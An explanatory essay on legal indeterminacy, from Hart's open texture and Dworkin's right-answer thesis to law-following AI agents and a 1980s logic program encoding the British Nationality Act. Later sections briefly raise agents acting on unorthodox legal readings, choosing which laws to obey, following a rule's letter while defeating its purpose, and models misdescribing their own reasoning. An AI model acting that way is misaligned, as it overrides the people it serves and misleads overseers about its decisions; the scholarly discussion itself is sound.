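# Open Texture, Legal Indeterminacy and Whether AI Can Apply Law Without Judgment

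## Hart, Dworkin and Critical Legal Studies on whether law settles every case

The law is indeterminate in a case when statutes, precedents, constitutional provisions and the accepted ways of reading them do not fix a single correct outcome. Philosophers of law disagree about how often this happens. Their argument usually starts from a case that nobody foresaw when the legislature passed the relevant rule. A judge has to decide the case anyway, and the question is whether the law already contains the answer or the judge has to supply one.

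H. L. A. Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, thought that rules settle most cases and leave judges to choose in the rest. Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who succeeded him, thought that even hard cases almost always have a correct legal answer. Members of Critical Legal Studies, an American scholarly movement that began in the 1970s, argued that legal materials can support opposing outcomes and that the choice between them is political.

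The dispute over whether law settles every case predates language models and AI agents, but it now bears on both. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as sending messages or running other software. Judgment here means weighing purposes, principles or values, and mechanical application means going from rule and facts to an outcome without such weighing. What these systems could do by mechanical application depends partly on how much judgment the law requires.

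### Hart's rule about vehicles in the park

The standard example, from a lecture Hart gave at Harvard in 1957, is a hypothetical legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park (Hart 1958, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*). The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart thought that people could not communicate with general words unless each word had some standard instances that nobody doubted. Those instances make up the core of the rule. The core is surrounded by a penumbra of cases to which the word neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to apply.

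Hart (1961) worked the idea out three years later in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He begins with two fathers teaching their sons to behave in church. One takes off his own hat and tells the boy to watch. The other states the rule that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The example leaves the child a good deal to guess (does it matter which hand he uses, or whether the hat goes under the seat?), while the stated rule seems to leave nothing. Hart argues that the difference is smaller than it looks. When an odd case turns up, the words of the rule don't settle it. They pick out the plain case, such as a car under a ban on vehicles, and the decider must ask whether the new thing resembles it closely enough in the respects that matter. Further rules about how to interpret rules do not remove the difficulty, since they too consist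 of general words. The decider can give good reasons for the conclusion, but it is "in effect a choice". Hart called this feature of rules their open texture, and the freedom it leaves to the judge discretion.

The phrase came from Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, who had used it in 1945 against the theory that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. Waismann's examples were bizarre: a substance that passes every test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation, a cat that grows to a gigantic size. Even a word with no fuzzy edges today, he argued, could become doubtful tomorrow in circumstances that nobody can now imagine. Hart's roller skates are nothing like that. As Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, pointed out, the legislators could perfectly well have thought of them and simply had cars in mind. Thornton (2023),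 in *Closing In on Open Texture*, also concludes that the two men described different things, and puts much of the confusion down to translation: Waismann's German phrase meant "the porosity of concepts", and the English version drops the concepts. (Waismann adopted the English phrase himself, so "mistranslation" is perhaps a strong word for it.)

Bix reads Hart as making a policy argument that officials could apply rules in a way that removes discretion, but would be unwise to do so. On the other reading, open texture is purely a fact about language, and no drafter could do anything about it. Hart's text gives some support to both. He wrote that natural languages are irreducibly open-textured, but immediately added that, language aside, we should not want, even as an ideal, a rule so detailed that it settled every application in advance.

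Hart gave two reasons why legislators cannot settle every case in advance, and summed them up by saying that we are "men, not gods". The first is ignorance of fact, since legislators cannot know every combination of future circumstances. The second is indeterminacy of aim. When a council bans vehicles from a park, it has decided that quiet there matters enough to exclude cars and buses. It has not decided whether quiet also matters more than the pleasure of children with an electric toy car, because it never compared the two. When the toy car appears, someone has to choose between these interests, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

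Hart then described a world in which none of this would arise. It would have a finite number of features, and we would know all of them and every way they could combine. Legislators could then provide for every possibility in advance, and no one applying a rule would face a fresh choice. Hart called this "a world fit for 'mechanical' jurisprudence". He assumes that people who could foresee every case could also decide them all. This runs the two handicaps together a little, because a legislator with a list of every possible case would still have to decide how much quiet to give up for how much pleasure.

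Hart thought that rules can settle cases in advance more easily in some areas of law than in others. Legislators can ban killing by a fairly strict rule because very few circumstances outweigh the importance of a life, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to state. A strict rule also works for which side of the road to drive on, because the choice hardly matters so long as it is clear. Nobody can list in advance the precautions that every situation will call for, so the law on careless injury demands "reasonable care" and lets courts say afterwards what that meant. The legislature may leave the question of a "fair rate" for an industry to a specialised agency. Hart was writing about such an agency when he denied that there was "one uniquely correct answer" to be found, though a student post from the University of Oxford (2024) is among the sources that quote the line as a remark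 about judges.

This left Hart between two opposing views. One was formalism, the view that legal outcomes can and should follow from legal rules without appeal to values outside them. A formalist can get certainty by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, choosing some features of the plain case and treating anything that has them as a vehicle whatever the consequences. Hart accepted that this could be done, but objected that it decides future cases without knowing what they will involve, and so applies the rule to some that any sensible person would have left out.

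The rule-sceptics, on the other side, held that talk of rules is a myth and that law is just what courts decide. Hart thought many of them were disappointed formalists who found that rules do not bind absolutely and concluded that there are no rules. He replied that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule". Someone who breaks a promise to visit a friend in order to look after a dangerously ill person has not shown that there is no rule about keeping promises. Hart also compared a supreme court, which has the last word on the law, to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling stands even when it is wrong, and it can be wrong because there is a scoring rule to apply. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

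*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* compares judges to chess players in reply to the sceptic who said that judges decide by hunch and look up the rule later. A good player moves without rehearsing the rules but still applies them, because the player would justify the move by the rule if challenged and would criticise others for breaking it. A baby who pushes the same piece to the same square is not applying the rules, because it would do neither.

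### Fuller's truck

Lon Fuller of Harvard replied to Hart's lecture in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. He largely accepted the penumbra but attacked the idea that language alone could fix a core, as Schauer (2008) stresses in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined that local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and that neighbours who think it an eyesore invoke the rule against vehicles. The truck is clearly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out, or even that "vehicle" in this rule covers it.

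Fuller argued that some cases look easy because we grasp the rule's purpose so quickly that we do not notice doing it. A rule against vehicles in a park keeps out a noisy car whether its purpose is to preserve quiet or to protect pedestrians. In his other example, a statute punishes sleeping in a railway station with a five-dollar fine. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. If the word "sleeping" alone decides the case, the passenger is guilty and the other man is not. Fuller asked whether a judge who released the passenger and fined the man with the blanket would have been unfaithful to the law.

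A determined formalist can reply that the truck is a vehicle, so the rule bans it, and that the silly result is a reason to amend the rule, not a sign that its meaning was unclear. That reply is coherent. But it saves the core by accepting the fault that Hart himself found in formalism, and by 1961 Hart was writing that the relevant resemblances depend partly on the aims one can attribute to the rule. I think Fuller established less than he hoped, but his point is still important: a judge who knows that a case falls within the ordinary meaning of the words does not yet know that it is an easy case.

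### Dworkin's right-answer thesis

Dworkin (1967) argued in *The Model of Rules* that where Hart saw a gap in the law, there was law that Hart's theory had left out. He based this argument on *Riggs v. Palmer*, which a New York court decided in 1889. A young man had murdered his grandfather, who had named him as an heir in his will. The will was valid, and the statutes on wills, read literally, gave the murderer his inheritance. The court refused it to him on the ground that no one may profit from his own wrong.

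No statute contained that maxim. Dworkin called it a principle, and he thought principles work differently from rules. A rule applies in an all-or-nothing way. If a will needs two witnesses and has only one, it is invalid. A principle has weight. It counts in favour of a result, but it may lose to a weightier principle in one case and still apply in later cases. If judges have a duty to take account of principles as part of the law, then a judge still has law to apply when no rule settles the case.

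Dworkin thought Hart's claim that judges have discretion was ambiguous. Suppose a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant may have to use judgment to decide who they are, but the order still governs his choice. Dworkin called this weak discretion, and he used the same term where an official merely has the final say. If the lieutenant says to take any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for choosing among them. Dworkin accepted that judges have weak discretion all the time. He accused the positivists (Hart's school, which holds that law depends on social facts such as enactment and needs no moral merit to be law) of inferring from this truism that judges have strong discretion.

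Dworkin invented Hercules, a judge of superhuman skill, learning and patience, to show what it would mean to find the law in a hard case. Hercules looks for the set of principles that best fits and best justifies the constitution, the statutes and the precedents as a whole. He first rejects any set that fits too poorly because it would make too much of the settled law a mistake. He then ranks the remaining sets by how well they justify the law as a matter of political morality.

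In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin has Hercules decide an English case about a mother who suffered shock when she saw her injured family in hospital, about two hours after a road accident. A principle that allows damages only for physical injury does not fit earlier decisions, which compensated people who suffered shock at the scene. A principle that allows damages for shock at the scene but never for shock later fits those decisions well enough, but Hercules can find no moral reason for drawing the line there. That leaves broader principles about foreseeable harm, some with a limit on ruinous liability and some without, and he has to decide which of these is fairer. Real judges can do only a small part of this, for the area of law in front of them.

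Dworkin (1978) argued in *No Right Answer?* that the mother's case could have a right answer even if able lawyers would disagree about it forever. Their disagreement would count against a right answer only if a proposition of law could not be true unless it could be demonstrated to everybody who knows the facts, and he saw no reason to accept that premise. Readers of *David Copperfield* argue over things that Dickens never stated about David, and they can sensibly call one view right because it makes better sense of the rest of the novel. Dworkin also argued that vague words need not make the law indeterminate. Suppose a statute makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and two people sign a contract on a Sunday. Even if the word is vague, the statute's effect on their contract also depends on the principles for reading statutes, and one of those might be that a court should not upset a bargain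 unless the word clearly applies. He allowed that the arguments on two sides might occasionally balance exactly, but thought such ties would be very rare in a legal system with plenty of settled law.

Dworkin's theory does not imply that judges can apply law mechanically. His ideal judge, Hercules, exercises no strong discretion, but he does more moral and political philosophy than any judge Hart described.

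### Hart's reply

Hart died in 1992, leaving an unfinished reply to Dworkin that his editors published as the *Postscript* to the second edition of *The Concept of Law* (Hart, 1994). In it he admitted that he had said far too little about principles and called this a serious mistake. But he denied that principles and rules differ in kind, and he used Dworkin's own example, *Riggs*, in which a principle overrode a clearly worded rule. If a principle can override a rule, he argued, the rule does not apply in an all-or-nothing way, so the difference between them must be one of degree.

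Hart also doubted that it takes Hercules to find legal principles. Courts had invoked the maxim that no one may profit from their own wrong for generations, and that record is enough to identify it as law. Even a judge who draws a principle out of the cases by interpretation must first know which cases and statutes count as settled law. Hart said a legal system needs a rule of recognition for this, the shared practice by which its officials identify valid law.

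Hart continued to maintain that judges have discretion in cases the law leaves open. He accepted that they look for a principle or purpose that existing law already exemplifies, rather than simply legislating. But in a hard case, different principles support competing analogies. Unless the law also contains a unique set of higher principles that ranks the lower ones, searching for principles only postpones the judge's choice. The judge should then act as a conscientious legislator would, but within much tighter limits, since a judge can decide only the case at hand and cannot enact a code. Hart cited some of the best judges, among them Holmes, Cardozo and Lord Reid, who had acknowledged this kind of choice when reflecting on their work, even though judges in court talk as if they always discover the law.

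Dworkin also objected that such law-making is undemocratic, and unjust to the loser, who learns of the law only after the event. Hart replied that legislatures often delegate limited powers to the executive, and can usually repeal what they dislike. He added that retrospective law is unfair because it upsets expectations based on clear law, and in these cases there was no clear law.

The remaining disagreement between Hart and Dworkin is hard to measure. Both describe a judge who weighs principles, gives reasons, and may reach a different result from an equally careful colleague. When that happens, Dworkin says that one of the judges is mistaken about the law, while Hart says that perhaps neither is. Hart even suggested, following Joseph Raz, that Dworkin's later theory had come very close to his own, in a draft opening that the editors kept in the notes to the *Postscript*. Their remaining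 disagreement depends largely on whether moral questions of the kind Hercules faces have right answers, which studying legal practice is unlikely to settle.

### The critics and their critics

Years before Hart's reply appeared in print, Critical Legal Studies scholars had also argued from the premise that principles compete, but they drew a much more sweeping conclusion than he did. In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), Duncan Kennedy found two opposed ideals in the American law of contract and property. Under the individualist ideal, people should look after themselves and stand by their bargains. Under the altruist ideal, people owe each other some sharing and sacrifice, so a court may release the weaker party from a harsh deal. Many decided cases support each ideal, so a lawyer can nearly always answer an opponent who relies on one by invoking the other. Kennedy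 saw no higher principle in the law that would determine where one stops and the other begins.

The argument from precedent concerns how far a past decision binds later courts. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords allowed a woman to sue the maker of a bottle of ginger beer that she said had contained a decomposed snail. The case can be read as setting a rule about drinks in opaque bottles, about food and drink, about manufactured goods, or about anyone whose carelessness might foreseeably injure a neighbour. Hart had conceded nearly all of this. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* he accepted that no formulation of the rule in a precedent is uniquely correct, and that a later court may narrow the rule by finding a new distinction or widen it by dropping a restriction. He still thought that the system of precedent produces a great many rules as definite as any statute.

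Mark Tushnet drew the opposite conclusion in *Following the Rules Laid Down* (1983). He argued that, with enough precedents and enough technique, a lawyer can always show either that today's decision is consistent with past ones or that it is not. He compared the judge to someone continuing the series 1, 3, 5, 7. The next numbers are 9 and 11 if the rule is "odd numbers", and 11 and 13 if it is "odd primes", counting 1 as a prime. With a complicated enough rule, they can be any numbers.

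In *The Player and the Cards* (1984), Joseph Singer argued that a fully determinate body of law would have to be comprehensive, consistent, and able to direct both decisions and its own revision, and that existing law does not meet these requirements. He acknowledged that lawyers predict a great many outcomes correctly, but he attributed this mostly to judges' shared habits and political assumptions rather than to the rules themselves.

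Dworkin replied in *Law's Empire* that the critics had confused competition with contradiction. Two principles contradict each other if nobody could consistently hold both. Self-reliance and concern for the weak only compete, as honesty and kindness do in private life, and a person can weigh them against each other without being incoherent. This is a good answer to the charge that the law is contradictory, but a weaker answer to the charge that it is open, because the critics can ask, as Hart did, where the weights come from.

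Lawrence Solum's *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987) challenged the strongest version of the critics' thesis, that a judge could justify any outcome in any case. Solum called the law determinate in a case if only one imaginable result is consistent with the legal materials, indeterminate if every imaginable result is, and underdeterminate if the law rules out some results but allows more than one. In Hart's toy car example, the law is underdeterminate. The judge may be free to let the child off or to find a breach of the rule, but cannot send the child to prison for life or give the family the park.

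Solum argued that many of the critics' examples prove only underdeterminacy, which need not make a case hard. If the law plainly makes a driver liable but leaves the exact damages open within a range, everyone still knows who has won. The number series shows that a deviant rule is always logically possible, but Solum thought it did not follow that a judge could put one forward in court and have colleagues treat it as law.

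Kenneth Kress, in *Legal Indeterminacy* (1989), emphasized how common easy cases are. Law professors mostly study appeals, and people rarely pay for an appeal when both sides can predict the outcome. Disputes that lawyers settle over the telephone and the countless acts that raise no legal question never reach the casebooks, so someone who reads only casebooks will overestimate how unsettled the law is. Kress accepted a moderate amount of indeterminacy but doubted that it threatened the legitimacy of courts, since the usual grounds for obeying them, such as a duty to support reasonably just institutions, do not require every case to have one answer.

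This reply is weaker against Singer's explanation of easy cases than against the strong thesis. He could agree that easy cases are everywhere and still say they are easy because judges share a culture. But that culture includes the accepted ways of reading a statute, and Hart had already described plain cases as those where people generally agree in their judgments. If such agreement is part of the legal materials, Singer has described how law becomes determinate. If it is not, the rules determine much less than they seem to, and an outsider who had the texts but not the shared habits could not count on reaching the same results.

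## Philosophical arguments about whether a machine can apply law without judgment

People who say that a machine could apply law mechanically may mean any of three things. They may mean that the process is a computation, in which a device follows a fixed procedure. They may mean that the outcome follows from the rule and the facts, so that nobody has to evaluate anything to reach it. Or they may mean that nobody, at any stage, has made a choice that a reasonable, well-informed person could dispute. A computer's work is mechanical in the first sense, which can lead people to assume that it is also mechanical in the other two.

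The fact that a machine works by computation does not show that it applies law without judgment. A program that settled every dispute about a ban on vehicles in a park by generating a random number would be pure computation, but its answers would not follow from the rule. A program that gave quiet three points and convenience two, and added them up, would be computing a weighing of values, with weights that somebody had to choose. A language model runs entirely on arithmetic, and it can produce an argument about what parks are for.

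Applying a rule can also require no evaluation and still rest on a disputable choice. Suppose the council defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. A gatekeeper can apply that definition without weighing anything, but the council chose it over others, and it keeps out electric wheelchairs. With a language model, such a choice can go unnoticed. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate readings. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that, to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts", used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its catalogue. The district in effect left the software to settle what counts as a depiction. People and institutions also settle ambiguous words all the time, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept, but courts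 do so through recognisable procedures and identifiable people, and others can appeal.

### A delivery robot at the park gate

Suppose a grocer uses an AI agent to plan deliveries, and the shortest route for a wheeled delivery robot runs through a park where a rule forbids vehicles. The robot is knee-high and electric, and moves at walking pace. The council passed the rule before such robots existed, and no court has ruled on whether they count as vehicles.

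On Hart's view, the rule's words do not settle the matter. The robot is like a car in having wheels, a motor and a commercial purpose, and like a pram in its speed and noise. The agent can look for the aims behind the rule, but the council never decided how much undisturbed walking it would give up for cheaper groceries, so the agent must choose. But its choice has less force than a judge's. A judge's ruling settles the dispute, while the agent's choice leaves the grocer with the risk that a court may later disagree.

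On Dworkin's view, the agent must find the reading that best fits and justifies the surrounding law. It might learn that the council admits mobility scooters but has never allowed ice-cream carts, even hand-pushed ones. A principle of protecting walkers from noise and danger would explain why scooters are allowed but not why carts are kept out, while a principle of keeping the park free of both commerce and traffic explains both decisions and counts against the robot. If that second principle also gives the better moral justification, the rule already forbids the robot, and an agent that sends it through has made a mistake about the law, even if nobody can prove it.

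A Critical Legal Studies scholar would expect the agent to find respectable arguments for either decision, such as that the council was only worried about litter from ice-cream carts. Letting the robot through favours firms that want free use of public ground, and their customers, while keeping it out favours people on foot and perhaps the couriers whose work it replaces. On this view, the agent takes a political side either way, and describing the decision as interpretation makes that harder to see.

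The agent could run the same software and print the same explanation in all three accounts, so knowing that it is a computer does not help anyone decide between them. The agent could also send the robot around the park, which is easy and sensible for one delivery. As a standing policy, however, this treats every doubtful case as a prohibition, which is itself a disputable choice.

### Arguments that machines could remove judgment

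The hope of removing judgment from law is much older than language models, and *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2025) traces it back at least to Jeremy Bentham. The paper cites Anthony D'Amato's *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977) for the view that machines can and should take over much of judging. Whether they can and whether they should are separate questions. A computer could replace a judge by issuing rulings that people obey, without anyone having shown that the rulings follow from the law. Even if the rulings did follow from the law, people could still have reasons to keep a human judge.

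A more recent version is the "legal singularity", a phrase that Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at Toronto, coined in 2016. In *The Legal Singularity*, Aidid and Alarie (2023) describe a future in which AI's ability to predict legal outcomes makes the law "functionally complete". In a passage that the University of Toronto Faculty of Law quoted before publication, they wrote that the law would become "extraordinarily more complex in its specification than it is today", yet fairer and far easier to know. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, calls the book the most developed statement of this programme for redesigning legal institutions, though in his subtitle he denies that the result would be a perfected legal order.

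Hart described two handicaps that legislators face, ignorance of future facts and indeterminacy of aim. More data and faster calculation would help with the first but not the second. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, discusses an example from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who in 2017 imagined that legislators would set only a general goal and a machine would turn it into a "microdirective" for each person at each moment. A driver with twelve years' experience might receive a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m., and would have nothing to interpret. But the goal in this example is traffic that is both safe and uninterrupted, and those aims conflict. Before any system can calculate the limit, somebody has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one injury, and no amount of data about drivers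 can settle that.

Prediction has a different limit because it depends on tracking the evaluations that judges make. A system trained on past decisions might forecast the robot case very accurately, and the grocer might need nothing more. But if judges began to follow the forecast, there would be no independent judgments left to track. The system's output would then be the law only because officials accepted it, which is close to the game Hart called scorer's discretion. An accurate forecast of what courts will do also doesn't show that the result is fairer.

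### Arguments that judgment only moves

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (2001) that the computers of the time could not reason by analogy as lawyers do. Anyone who says the delivery robot is more like a mobility scooter than an ice-cream cart needs a principle for deciding which similarities matter, and Sunstein thought finding this principle takes evaluation. He presented this as a limit of current technology that might change, and language models can now propose such principles on request. But his point about analogy still applies, because any person or machine that draws the comparison relies on a view of what matters.

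Some writers still claim that the limit is permanent. Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that tasks with "normative open texture", where a norm does not determine its own application to new cases, will remain difficult for AI even with larger models and better data. More data cannot reveal an answer that does not exist, but a human judge is in the same position and decides anyway. The judge has authority to decide and responsibility for the result, which the model lacks. Li treats responsibility as a separate matter of how institutions work, which can change.

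Coan and Surden make a more careful argument, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment". They claim that value judgment can move between people, or between stages of a decision, but that when it disappears from one stage "it inevitably pops up somewhere else". They do not claim that people interpret constitutions better than machines. In mid-2024 they asked two models whether the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private houses, would stop the governor of Colorado from moving into someone's home uninvited. GPT-4o answered that the amendment did not apply, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude 3 Opus answered that it did, because it covers any agent of the government. Both answers were confident and well argued, and each depended on an unstated choice between a narrow and a broad reading. A judge who relied on one of them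 would have settled on a reading by choosing a model. Coan and Surden also ran a small simulation with real Supreme Court questions, in which the wording of the request often changed the outcome.

The comparison with physics is loose, as they acknowledge, since nobody can measure how much judgment a legal system contains. They also think some constitutional disputes have clear answers, which a model might help to settle quickly, and this seems to conflict with a strict reading of "conservation". The argument is more convincing for hard cases, because if the law leaves a question open, the answer must come from somewhere else. Even then, it matters who makes the judgment. If the council votes in public to exclude delivery robots, judgment moves from the gatekeeper to elected people whom residents can vote out, whereas if a software company's default setting excludes them, it moves to people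 the residents have probably never heard of.

Günther objects mainly to the ideal of a perfect law that tells each person exactly what to do, combined with perfect compliance that ensures they do it. He thinks that citizens who received individual directives could no longer put themselves in one another's place, and that people who never had to work out what a norm requires would lose the ability to do so, and with it the ability to criticise the law. He also holds that norms guide people who are free to deviate from them, whereas a program simply runs. These are reasons not to want such a system, but they do not prove that it could not be built. The freedom to deviate also differs from judgment about what a rule means, since a driver can know the speed limit precisely and still break it. The loss of moral skill is an empirical prediction, for which Günther cites other scholars' arguments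 but no measurements. He accepts that a chip that enforces speed limits may be justified, and treats the matter as one of degree.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

A further argument is that a machine might never break a rule and still not be following it. According to Paul Boghossian's *Epistemic Rules* (2008), an agent follows a rule only if it accepts the rule and acts in line with it, and the acceptance explains the action and makes it rational. Suppose the delivery robot stays out of the park only because its map is missing the footpath. Like the baby in Hart's chess example, it conforms to the rule, but the rule plays no part in what it does.

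The neighbours may not care, as long as the robot stays out, but the difference shows when something changes, such as when an update adds the footpath to the map. Many different rules could also produce the same good record. A system trained on examples of lawful conduct may have learned a rule that matches the law in all of them but departs from it in the next case.

This is a strong argument against trusting a clean record, but it does not show that machines can only conform. A language model can be given the text of the rule, cite it in support of a decision and criticise another agent for breaking it, which are the outward signs that Hart looked for. It is still uncertain whether the cited rule explains the decision. Coan and Surden warned that the models of 2024 did not necessarily describe their own reasoning accurately. Human judges have faced the same suspicion since the rule-sceptics.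 Even a machine that met Boghossian's conditions would need judgment to decide what the rule required in a new case.

### Caputo's comparison of models with judges

If judgment is unavoidable, the practical question is how to constrain whoever exercises it. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, first written in 2024, Caputo (2026) argues that legal philosophers and AI researchers have been working on the same problem. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. A judge finds a pattern in earlier cases and extends it to a new one, much as a language model extends patterns from its training data to a new request. In both settings, several extensions may fit the earlier cases or data equally well, or the one that fits best may be unacceptable. Judges then turn to principle, justice or policy, and developers try to instil principles such as helpfulness and fairness.

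The shared difficulty is that the people who write the principles cannot foresee the cases they will apply to. In an earlier paper, *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) points out that a model given a general principle will apply it according to its own learned sense of the words, which may not be what its developers meant. The paper suggests borrowing the way courts fill in a rule through decisions. People who endorse "fairness" would also judge concrete, model-generated examples, and their verdicts would specify what they meant by the word. Caputo draws here on Sunstein's idea that people can agree on what to do in a case while disagreeing about why.

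The comparison is weakest on authority. A precedent binds even a judge who thinks it wrong, because a court with the power to decide the question set it. Training data shapes a model's output, but a sentence does not gain authority by being common on the internet. A judge also decides in public, gives reasons that later lawyers can attack, and may be reversed on appeal. The comparison therefore explains well why instructions to a model run into open texture, but it does less to explain why anyone should accept the model's way of resolving it.

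### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The authors worry about "AI henchmen", agents that do whatever the person or body they serve wants. A government that replaced its officials with such agents would lose the people who might have refused an unlawful order. Developers could instead train agents on moral values of their own choosing, but the public never agreed to those values. Law in a democracy has a better claim to legitimacy, as well as recognised sources and courts to settle disputes about it.

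Earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would first have to translate the law into computer code, because machines could not interpret ordinary legal language. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the models of 2025 could already read and reason about laws as written, "with some reliability", so hard-coding was unnecessary. An agent could look up the park rule, check for amendments, read related decisions and ask a lawyer about a hard case. Claims about what models cannot do have quickly gone out of date. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025 (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

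This answers the objection that a machine cannot handle terms that nobody has defined for it, but not Hart's point that a fully competent reader may find that the law leaves a question open. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may meet a case where the law is "genuinely indeterminate", and in their research agenda they ask how it should then reason.

How much this matters depends on the law. Extortion and murder have large, clear cores, and an agent that refused only plain crimes would prevent a great deal of harm. But the proposal is most ambitious about government, where agents would have to respect constitutional limits on power. Those limits are often vague, and people dispute them most fiercely in a crisis, when a refusal would matter most.

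An AI agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues fear that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which could destabilise the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. That would tie it to a human authority and give it something definite to estimate, even where Hart would say there is no law to find. The prediction has to exclude some possibilities, such as bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or obtaining a pardon, which should not make conduct count as lawful. Federal judges in the United States already make constrained predictions of this sort when they apply state law on a question that the state's highest court has not decided.

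Predicting how a court would rule fails where no court is likely to rule, and many rules that bind the executive branch never reach court. Prediction also yields only a probability. If the agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that a court would allow the delivery robot, someone still has to decide how much risk of illegality is acceptable. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that open, but doubt that an agent should avoid every action it predicts may be unlawful. They add that if a single district judge could change how every agent interprets a law, that judge's mistakes would spread much further than they do now. They suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

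An agent that asked a lawyer about every legal question would lose much of its usefulness, so it must first recognise which cases are hard. Fuller's truck shows why that is difficult, since a case can fall clearly within the words of a rule and still be hard. The lawyer can advise on whether the rule covers the robot, and perhaps share responsibility for the decision, but has no more power than the agent to settle what the rule means.

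### Textualism, purposivism and what legal alignment leaves open

At the 2025 workshop, participants asked whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who reads a rule by the meaning of its words, or a purposivist, who reads it by the aim it serves. Whether a delivery robot counts as a vehicle would depend on ordinary usage for a textualist agent and on what the council was trying to protect for a purposivist one. Human judges disagree about these methods, so no single one governs every case. A developer who built one method into millions of agents would settle the matter for all of them before anyone had brought a case. The workshop proceedings note that society would have to be comfortable with carrying out such choices automatically and on a large scale. They add that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, and that seldom-enforced rules could start to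 have effects the legislators never intended.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) list the interpretive method as one of several design decisions, along with which country's law applies and how certain an agent must be. They place law-following AI within a wider field they call legal alignment. This field would also apply legal methods of interpretation to developers' own rules for their models, and would use legal relationships, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, as patterns for how an agent should treat its user.

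Kolt and colleagues respond to indeterminacy by arguing that every set of instructions in ordinary language is open to interpretation, including the ones developers already write, and that law at least has precedents, interpretive canons and rules about who decides. This is a good reason to prefer law to a company's list of principles, but it does not tell the agent whether to send the robot through the park. They deliberately avoid choosing between Hart, Dworkin and other theorists, which does no harm while the theories recommend the same conduct. However, a designer has to decide whether an agent facing an open question should choose for itself, search for the best justification or defer to somebody else.

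They are sure that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws supporting genocide or slavery, but less sure about an extractive tax that harms most of the population and that nobody has challenged. An agent that can distinguish these cases is making moral judgments that the law does not supply, and one that chooses which laws to obey could weaken the rule of law. They also ask how to stop agents from following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. They raise the possibility that an agent might accept the law as a standard for its own conduct, which Hart called the internal point of view, and not merely avoid penalties. They also see a circularity if AI systems help write the laws that are supposed to constrain them.

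Kolt and colleagues judged in 2026 that AI systems could not yet effectively make the complex normative judgments that reasoning from precedent requires, or reason from general principles of justice as Dworkin's theory demands. They expected AI systems to improve. Law-following AI was meant to make it unnecessary to translate legal rules into machine-readable code, but they still listed this older approach among the methods worth pursuing because it might represent some of the law more accurately.

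## What happened when law was written as computer code

Before language models could read a statute, anyone who wanted a computer to apply one had to translate it into a program by hand. Several people who tried this published detailed accounts of the work, including the points where they had to decide something the legislature had left open.

### The British Nationality Act as a set of rules

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student in a research group at Imperial College London, spent two months turning most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules, without a legal expert. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, explain that they chose the act because it was fairly self-contained and so new that it had no case law. The act came to about 500 rules. Roughly 150 of them, on how people acquire citizenship, ran on a microcomputer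 of the time.

The group wrote the rules in a form of logic used by the programming language Prolog, where each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Section 1(1) of the act covers people born in the United Kingdom to a parent who is a British citizen or has settled there. As a rule it looks roughly like this:

> X acquires British citizenship on date D under section 1(1)
> **if** X's place of birth is in the United Kingdom
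> **and** D is X's date of birth
> **and** D is 1 January 1983 or later
> **and** on D, X's father or mother was a British citizen or had settled in the United Kingdom.

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program starts from the conclusion that he is and checks each condition for it. This may involve applying another rule (such as the act's definition of "settled"), comparing two dates, or prompting the user for Peter's place of birth. Once the program has the answers, the result follows without anyone exercising judgment, and the user can call up the rule and the facts behind each step.

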